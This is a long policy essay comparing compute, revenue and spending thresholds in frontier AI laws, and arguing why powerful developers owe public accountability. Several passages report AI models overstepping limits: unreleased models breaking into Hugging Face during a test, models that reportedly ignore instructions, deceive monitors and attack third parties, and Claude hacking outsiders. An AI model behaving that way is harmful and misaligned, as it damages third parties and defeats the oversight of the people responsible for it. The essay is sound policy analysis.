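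Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance and, more loosely, for how many people its products reach. Accountants already calculate it, but the figure is always somewhat out of date. California and New York use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales rose sharply in January would stay in the category with lighter requirements until the following January. Both states also include the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so a ten-person laboratory owned by an oil company could count as large.

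Spending on AI is a proxy for how hard a company is working to advance the frontier, and a spending threshold can cover a developer years before it has customers. It is hard to decide which spending to count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training, so a developer that doubles its safety testing budget moves slightly closer to the next tier of duties. Few companies would cut testing for that reason, because testing is a small part of a billion-dollar budget.

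### The thresholds

California's SB 53 and the amended version of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer, and is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with much the same figures died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it.

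In California and New York, frontier developers below the revenue line must only provide basic facts about each new model, make honest statements about its risks, and report critical safety incidents. The main penalty clause in each state's law applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties risks little.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users, a power that neither state law gives to an official.

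| Law or bill | Training compute | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test | No test |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year | No test |
| EU AI Act, model with systemic risk | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission | No test | No test |
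| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million over 36 months | At least $1 billion over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion over 36 months | At least $10 billion over 36 months |

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is the most graduated of these schemes. Each tier would add duties to those of the tier below. To move up a tier, a company would have to pass both a revenue test and a spending test. Both tests would include affiliates, and the calculation would restart on the first day of every month. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat,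 introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions, the extent of outside involvement and any assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its framework. A developer in the bottom tier doesn't need a framework, so its report could be short. It would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The federal bill drops California's condition that stolen weights or loss of control must lead to death or injury to count as critical safety incidents. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably qualify, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

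A large frontier developer would also have to publish a framework that meets minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to review its compliance. The auditor can see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine systems. Its report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but must show competence and have access to people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Lawyers would have to work out whether Accenture's business helping to sell Claude counts as such an interest.

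A very large frontier developer needs all of this and an adequacy review. It must retain an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe its remedies, and the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether they are adequate. The IVO cannot stop a release itself, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

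The bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Applicants for a licence propose their own methods for judging this, and the Under Secretary decides whether those methods are sound. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

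The developer would choose its own IVO. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects a market in which assessors compete on quality and price and lose their licences for shoddy work. Competition could equally reward leniency, so a lot depends on how assessors are licensed. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But people harmed by such a model could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. That immunity should attract assessors to a new and risky line of work, but it also leaves them with little reason to be rigorous other than the threat of losing their licences.

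A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each ordinary violation, and every day counts as a separate violation. A company that went a year without its required audit could therefore face up to $365 million, while California's limit is $1 million for a single violation.

The emergency powers would apply regardless of a developer's revenue or spending. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including purely internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

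The July text would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois statute as the clause's targets.

The bill has made little visible progress. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, had been pushing for a committee session that month to amend it. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the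 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the thresholds could still change.

If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in AI legislation from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

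### Four invented developers

Suppose four developers sell their models in California, New York and the European Union. Suppose also that New York's amended act is in force and that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act with the figures in the July text.

| | Start-up | Mid-sized company | Giant | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of its best model | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^24 |
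| Revenue last year | $8 million | $300 million | $30 billion | $5 million |
| Revenue over three years | $10 million | $600 million | $50 billion | $10 million |
| AI spending over three years | $12 billion | $1.5 billion | $45 billion | $60 million |

The start-up has rich backers and hardly any customers. The small laboratory has found a cheap way to train a general-purpose model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

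| | Start-up | Mid-sized company | Giant | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Basic report on each model; incident reports | Same as the start-up | Adds a framework, risk assessments and summaries of internal-use risks | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | Basic report on each model; incident reports | Same as the start-up | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Nothing |
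| EU AI Act | Full duties for systemic risk | Full duties for systemic risk | Full duties for systemic risk | Basic documentation, unless the Commission designates the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Report on each model; incident reports; emergency orders apply | Adds a framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration | Adds an IVO's adequacy review at least every six months | Nothing |

The start-up has almost no obligations in the United States, although it has spent more than the federal bill's $10 billion threshold for the very large tier. King identifies this as a loophole. If the start-up sold $60 million of subscriptions, it would become a large developer and have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. It would not need an IVO until it had sold more than $5 billion over three years, and by then its models might be several generations newer. European law applies to it immediately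 because that law's criteria concern only the model.

The mid-sized company has more duties under the federal bill than under either state law, but slightly different finances would reverse the order. If it had earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years, California would count it as large and require a framework, but it would fall just short of the federal bill's second tier. Under the July text's limits on state law, it might then not have had to publish a framework at all. Trahan's revision would leave California's requirement in place.

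None of the American rules cover the small laboratory, whose model is the most obvious danger of the four. Even the federal emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commission could designate the model once it learned what the model could do, but the laboratory might not have tested for that, and no one would have been required to check.

King would require an IVO for any developer that passes either the revenue or the spending test. That would cover the start-up, but it might also cover a bank with $6 billion in revenue that had spent a few million dollars fine-tuning another company's frontier model, since the bill counts the operations from the original training run. A test based on spending alone would cover the start-up but not the bank. Neither change would affect the small laboratory.

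### Why ask more of bigger companies?

Much of the cost of an outside review doesn't depend on the developer's size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, which is about 0.003% of the giant's revenue last year but a fifth of the small laboratory's. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argues that tying duties to substantial AI investment lets smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who leads the tech trade group CCIA, made a related complaint about state laws, saying at a panel that inconsistent rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on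 AI Regulation*, 2026).

This is a good argument for exempting the small laboratory from an annual audit, but not for exempting the start-up. A company funded by investors can spend far more than it earns from customers. A $1 million audit would cost the start-up a tenth of its three-year revenue, but less than 0.01% of what it spent on AI.

The shortage of qualified reviewers matters more than money. If every frontier developer needed an adequacy review twice a year, the few people able to do one would have less time for the largest developers, whose reviews take longest. King compares a compliance audit to glancing at a student's essay to see that it answers the question, and an adequacy review to judging whether its arguments are sound. It makes sense to reserve adequacy reviews for the companies where a mistake would do the most damage.

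The developers that pose the most risk are usually the largest. A large developer's model serves more people, its internal models do more of its research, and it has enough computing power to run many copies of a misbehaving system. But a small developer's model can also enable serious harm. A terrorist needs only one copy of a model that can help make a virus, and might prefer one from a company with no security team.

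### The 2024 veto and smaller models

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, his central worry was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider where people used a system, so it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

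Supporters of the bill could answer that leaving small models unregulated is no reason to leave large ones unregulated. Regulating models by use also leaves gaps, because people who steal a model don't seek approval for how they use it, and a model that breaks out of a test environment has no approved use.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so its heaviest duties reach fewer companies than a compute test alone would. SB 1047 could have blocked a release, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. That difference helps reconcile his two decisions, since a crude threshold does less harm when crossing it has milder consequences. California's legislators also accepted Newsom's point about smaller models, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then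 need further legislation. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

Most of the serious incidents known so far, such as the Hugging Face break-in, involved the largest developers, which suggests that size is a reasonable guide to danger at present. But large developers also run the most elaborate tests, and journalists and outside researchers watch them most closely, so a small developer might have the same problem and not know about it.

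### Better training methods

Compute thresholds go out of date even if they are set correctly at first. Suppose that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, so a developer could then reproduce it without crossing even the European threshold.

Developers can also reduce the training compute a model needs by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a bigger one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some distilled models, but the amended act's definition of a frontier model does not mention them. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives deals with distillation only in emergencies, when an order against one model can extend to later models the developer trains on its outputs. None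 of these compute measures counts the operations a model uses after training, when it may work on a problem for hours.

As budgets grow and more companies can afford to train with 10^26 operations, a fixed threshold covers models that are well behind the leaders and pose little danger. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and allows the official to raise them but not lower them. King objects that more efficient training might make a lower threshold necessary. He would let the Under Secretary move the compute threshold in either direction, and preferably also cover any model that scores high enough on tests the Commerce Department chooses.

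Companies reasonably object to a threshold that can fall, because they want to know the rules before they spend money, and an official who can lower the limit can extend the law to businesses that Congress never considered. Capability tests are also unpredictable, since a developer learns whether the law covers its model only after training it, and may have a reason not to test it thoroughly. The tests also become less useful over time, as ExploitBench did. These are reasons to keep a compute threshold as the normal trigger. The Commission's power to designate individual models deals with the exceptions while keeping the rules more predictable. If the Commerce Department had the same power, it could bring the small laboratory under the law, provided someone noticed the model.

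### Large companies and their rivals

Size thresholds weaken the suspicion that large companies support regulation to hold back smaller competitors, since those competitors are exempt. Large companies could complain that a start-up with a better model can launch it without a framework, an audit or an IVO. They could also lose customers to a company that has no assessor if they delay a release until their own assessor finishes.

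Thresholds can still favour the largest developers indirectly. These developers already have compliance departments and published frameworks, while a growing rival would have to assemble both within 90 days of crossing a threshold. An assessment by a federally licensed organisation would also help them reassure cautious banks. Any company just under a threshold has some reason to stay there, although few would turn away sales or cut research to avoid an audit that costs less than a day of their spending. Counting affiliates together makes it hard to avoid a threshold by splitting the company.

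### Regulating the company or the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier AI rules to the largest developers as companies, based on a measure such as annual spending on AI research, rather than to each model above a compute threshold. A developer could have many problems that no test of a single model would reveal, such as staff handling weights carelessly or using an unreleased system to run unsupervised experiments. These practices also persist from one model to the next, while the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps changing.

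The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July 2026, illustrates the problem with focusing on models. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in involved an unreleased model and began during a test. A rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would have been more relevant.

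Rules based on a company's size can miss a dangerous model built by a small company, as a law triggered by a billion dollars of spending would. They may also impose reviews on a company that spends heavily on AI without building anything dangerous, though that mistake does fairly little harm. Rules based on the model are better suited to deciding about a particular release. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a covered model's potential for cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

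Most of the laws combine rules based on the model with rules based on the company. SB 53 uses the model to decide who is a frontier developer and the company's revenue to decide who must have a framework. The FRONTIER Act goes further towards regulating companies, because the IVO examines governance and internal use as well as the models. The July bill still requires a developer to have trained a model above 10^26 operations before any of this applies. A rule based only on the company would drop that condition, so a developer that had spent $10 billion on many smaller models would also need a review.

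Neither approach works well after a model's weights have left the developer. An auditor can examine the company for years while copies of an old model run on computers that the company doesn't control. The most useful checks against that danger are of the particular model before release and of the security of the servers that hold it.

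## Why would influence or a public role add to what a developer owes?

Thresholds of compute, revenue and spending determine which companies a law covers, but they don't explain why a company should answer to people who neither own it nor buy from it. There are four main reasons to think it should: it has power over those people, it won their trust with promises, they cannot avoid the risks it creates, or it does work that normally belongs to public bodies.

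### Power over people who never granted it

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two models of who may hold the powerful to account. Under the delegation model, it is whoever gave them their power. The World Bank would then answer to the governments that created and fund it, and the US Treasury secretary would have a strong claim on it. Under the participation model, it is the people their decisions affect, so the Bank would answer to poor people in the countries where it lends.

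The difference is hard to see in national elections, because voters both give a government its power and live under its decisions. In a company, these are two different groups. Shareholders delegate power to the managers, but nobody delegated to a developer the power to build a system that might help someone make a virus. Grant and Keohane observe that multinational firms, like states and campaign groups, were created without authorisation from anyone representing the world's population. People who look for accountability only where someone has delegated power will overlook what firms owe to outsiders.

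Applied to a frontier developer, the argument runs like this:

1. A developer's choices about testing, release and security can kill or injure people outside the company, or ruin them financially.
2. Those people did not agree to the risk and cannot stop the company from taking it.
3. Anyone with such power over others owes them an explanation and should face consequences for abusing it, however they came by the power.
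4. So the developer owes an account to those people as well as to its shareholders.

Developers can hardly dispute the danger, since their own frameworks describe models that could kill thousands. Amodei also accepts much of the rest of the argument. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprints, he wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day, and he called "strong antibodies against corporate power" healthy. However, criticism alone does not make a company accountable.

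The claim that power creates a duty to everyone it affects is the easiest part of the argument to attack. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected gave people a right to take part in decisions, anyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. A frontier developer affects nearly everybody, from illustrators who lose work to pensioners whose funds hold its shares. The claim becomes workable if it covers only grave harm that people cannot avoid, which is roughly what safety frameworks cover, and if it gives people less than a right to decide. For example, a town below a dam can reasonably demand to see the inspection report.

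The people at risk from a dangerous model include most of the world, and they cannot meet as a forum, so somebody has to act for them. Campaign groups volunteer, but nobody elected them and they make mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an oil installation in the North Sea, and later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the oil on board. Governments have a better mandate, but it comes only from their own citizens.

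Another difficulty is that accountability, as Grant and Keohane use the word, means judgement after the fact, such as impeachment. They contrast it with checks and balances, such as a president's veto, which require someone else's consent before an action takes effect. The prospect of punishment can deter people beforehand, but punishment cannot undo a pandemic. If the argument from power holds for harms that severe, it supports giving an outsider, such as a court or an agency, the power to stop a release, as well as requiring the developer to explain itself.

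### Trust that a company won with promises

Suppose a developer announces that it will test every model for biological risk. Engineers turn down other jobs to join it, customers choose it over a rival, and legislators put off a strict law. All of them give something up because they believe the company, but none can see its test logs. The company benefits from their trust, so it should have to show that the trust is justified. This duty is narrower than the one that comes from power, because the company owes it only to people who relied on its promise, and only for what it promised.

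State attorneys general are trying to hold OpenAI to its public claims about responsibility and safety. Eight states sued the company in October 2026, mostly over harm to children and other users of ChatGPT. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, who alleges that OpenAI's claims to be responsible led people to "trust and rely on" it more, which increased its user base, revenue and market lead. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive because it was developing models that ignore instructions, deceive monitors and attack third parties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,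 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Officials also rely on developers' promises. In October 2025 California Attorney General Bonta's office agreed not to object to OpenAI's corporate restructuring. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the attorney general was "expressly and solely relying" on information and assurances from OpenAI. If an assurance proves false, the state can argue that OpenAI obtained the agreement on false grounds.

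Donors have a similar complaint in principle. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years and accused its leaders of stealing a charity by building a business on it. He wanted more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury found he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors. Such deadlines favour a company that gradually weakens its promises, because nobody can be sure when the breach occurred.

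Reliance is a poor basis for industry-wide rules, because a developer that promised nothing would owe nothing. But it can add to the minimum that every developer owes. A developer that uses its reputation for safety to recruit and sell should also produce evidence for that reputation.

The reliance also has to be reasonable. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "a living document" and publishes each change. People therefore have a weak complaint if they assumed that a particular clause would never change, but a strong one if they assumed that the company was following the version in force.

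### Risks that people cannot avoid

*ICANN Inc*, a paper about the private organisation that manages the internet's address system, describes how private corporations answer for their conduct to their members or shareholders, to courts and public authorities, and to customers, who can leave for a competitor. Competition works well when the customer bears the risk, as when someone who dislikes a bank's fees moves the account.

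Bystanders can't protect themselves by switching to another developer, so they need someone who can question the company on their behalf. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, so no boycott of OpenAI's products could have protected Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Competition can even increase the danger to bystanders, because customers who want looser safeguards can leave a strict developer for a lax one.

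Many businesses endanger outsiders, but few people think an oil refinery must answer to the whole world. It owes its neighbours compliance with its permits, access for inspectors and damages if it poisons them. That is a good reason to regulate AI developers much as governments regulate refineries. But a refinery's neighbours know who they are and can attend a permit hearing, unlike many of the people a developer might endanger. Damages would also be inadequate for harm on the scale that safety frameworks describe, because very few companies could pay hundreds of billions of dollars.

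Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, argue instead that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI and can help society withstand its dangers. They compare this to car safety, which improved through better roads, seat-belt laws and traffic laws while people kept driving. Wide access probably does help defenders, but the comparison supports outside rules, because legislatures imposed the seat-belt and traffic laws.

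Bystanders cannot avoid the risks of a dangerous model, even if a small laboratory built it. This is a reason to hold every developer of such a model to account, but not to ask more of the influential or famous ones.

### Work that belongs to the public

Public bodies generally have to give reasons for their decisions, keep records and release many of them on request, because they act in the public's name and people cannot switch to another government. Companies sometimes do the work of public bodies. If the duties depended only on legal form, a government could escape them by hiring a contractor, so some of them should apply to whoever does the work. They should cover only that work. A company that runs a city's emergency line should keep records of the calls, but need not release the records of its video games division.

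American law accepts only a small part of this argument. Courts rarely treat a contractor as part of the state, and freedom-of-information laws mostly cover government agencies. For frontier developers, the argument has to be tested against the public roles they have actually taken on.

### OpenAI's charitable mission

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". So at least one official has a legal mandate to speak for nearly everyone a developer might harm, whereas the argument from power provides no such representative.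 The mandate exists only because OpenAI's founders chose to incorporate a charity in Delaware.

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have removed the nonprofit from control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed its plans for more than a year with outside lawyers and financial advisers. She and Bonta allowed the restructuring in October 2025 on conditions that went well beyond the usual supervision of a company:

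- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair can attend the business's board meetings but cannot be a director of the business.
- The business must report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
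- Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change.

The committee's power is unusual because it lets a body outside management require more caution than the safety framework does. But neither state requires the committee to tell the public when it has considered halting a release or why it decided not to. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, expects the attorneys general to act if OpenAI breaks the letter or the spirit of the agreements.

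Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. OpenAI is still bound by the conditions that California tied to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and those conditions deal with safety separately.

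The Hugging Face break-in came nine months after the agreements. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 1 October. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said that companies which develop frontier models have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that the models neither carry out nor enable cyberattacks, even during testing. He applied this to all frontier developers, whatever their origins. His lawsuit relied on the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and on the claim that OpenAI had become a public nuisance. He could have brought such claims against a company that had never been a charity. OpenAI's charitable origin did give the state regular meetings, advance notice and a committee with a veto. The meetings are private, so outsiders can't tell whether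 they gave Bonta any warning.

### Anthropic's public benefit status

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose in its charter and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Although this resembles the participation model, Delaware's statute expressly denies those people any right to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, and the courts will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in the outcome. The statute requires a report to shareholders only, once every two years, whereas California obtained an annual public report from OpenAI.

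The stock market listing did make such suits easier to bring. Shareholders in a private company need to hold 2% of its shares to sue, while $2 million of stock is enough in a listed company. A single pension fund can now sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the public purpose, but a hospital attacked with Claude's help still cannot.

Anthropic also created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Under the original design, trustees with no financial stake in the company would elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. They would also choose their own successors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had a role in the safety framework. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

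The Trust's power to approve reviewers makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a lenient one. But the trustees do not answer to the public they are supposed to benefit. Grant and Keohane describe trustees as people who use their own judgement and whom others then hold to the duties of their office. Nobody outside Anthropic has the right to hold its trustees to their duties, so members of the public cannot require the trustees to explain why they approved a reviewer or let a report pass without one. Anthropic could partly address this, at little expense, by having the Trust publish its decisions and its reasons.

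### A developer that drafts the law

A company that writes a bill does part of a legislator's job, but legislators publish their bills, vote in the open and face elections. The public learned of Anthropic's draft federal bill only when Politico reported it on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, a court could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Of all government bodies, only the Commerce Department could act to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

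Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the company had taken the damage threshold from California law. It did, but that law, SB 53, uses the figures to define the risks that a developer must assess and describe. Anthropic's draft would use them as a condition for stopping a model, and would also require the danger to be imminent. A threshold that is tolerable for deciding which risks to document may be far too high for deciding when to stop a model. The Hugging Face break-in would have fallen well short of it. By Cimino's account, which thezvi reprints, the draft does at least require developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and it allows a court to halt internal use as well as public release.

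Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories have offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it gives auditors better access to information than that Act does, but objects that auditors would not need a licence and so would compete to be the cheapest and least troublesome. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi, the journalist Kelsey Piper concludes that Anthropic is terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. The company had some reason to be afraid, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June.

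The argument from public function supports a duty for Anthropic to publish what it asks legislators to enact. It cannot require the company to stay out of lawmaking, because companies have a right to lobby and elected members still decide what becomes law. In June Anthropic had said publicly that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the company's own proposals. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argues that the draft fails this test, a comparison he could not have made without the leak. The stakes are also rising. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

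Accuracy matters as much as openness when a company advises the government about its own products. According to Calvin, Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Congress has few experts of its own on such questions, so a self-serving explanation could shape a law before anyone corrects it.

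### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Governments also make demands of developers with public roles, and these can conflict with safety commitments. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and in October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

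The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The government is right that an army that depends on a model needs to know the supplier won't change it in the middle of an operation. That concern could justify requiring the supplier to give notice of changes, let the military test every version, and explain any refusal built into the model. Each of these duties would make Anthropic more accountable to a customer that relies on it.

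Excluding the company is a different kind of response. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability requires standards both sides recognise as legitimate, and that coercion without them is only a constraint, even when people call it "holding someone accountable". Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the standard itself, namely whether a supplier may limit what the state does with its product. The Americans whom the military might have watched also had an interest in the answer but were not party to the contract. If a public role adds to what a developer owes, the extra duty is to the public, whose interests may differ from what officials want.

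### Platforms and banks

Some industries already have rules that give companies extra duties because of their place in society. The European Union's Digital Services Act bases these duties on an online platform's number of users. International bank supervisors base them on an estimate of how much damage a bank's failure would cause to the rest of the financial system.

| | Very large online platforms in the EU | Globally systemic banks |
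|---|---|---|
| Trigger | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population | A score for size, links to other institutions, how hard the bank is to replace, complexity and cross-border business |
| Extra duties | Assess and reduce risks to society each year; pay for an annual independent audit; give approved researchers access to data | Hold extra capital; plan for an orderly collapse; accept closer supervision |
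| Main outside check | The European Commission, which can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover | National supervisors, often with staff inside the bank |

Duties based on reach take account of both a company's power and its public role. A platform used by a tenth of Europeans can affect an election or teenagers' health in ways that a small forum can't. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, such a platform chooses its own auditor, as frontier developers do, but the auditor can't sell it related services in the year before or after the audit, and the European Commission receives the report. In December 2025 the Commission used the act to fine X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data.

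OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, more than enough to make it a candidate for designation under these rules. But the duties that come with designation mainly concern issues such as illegal content, elections and minors, so outsiders would learn little from them about risks from biological weapons.

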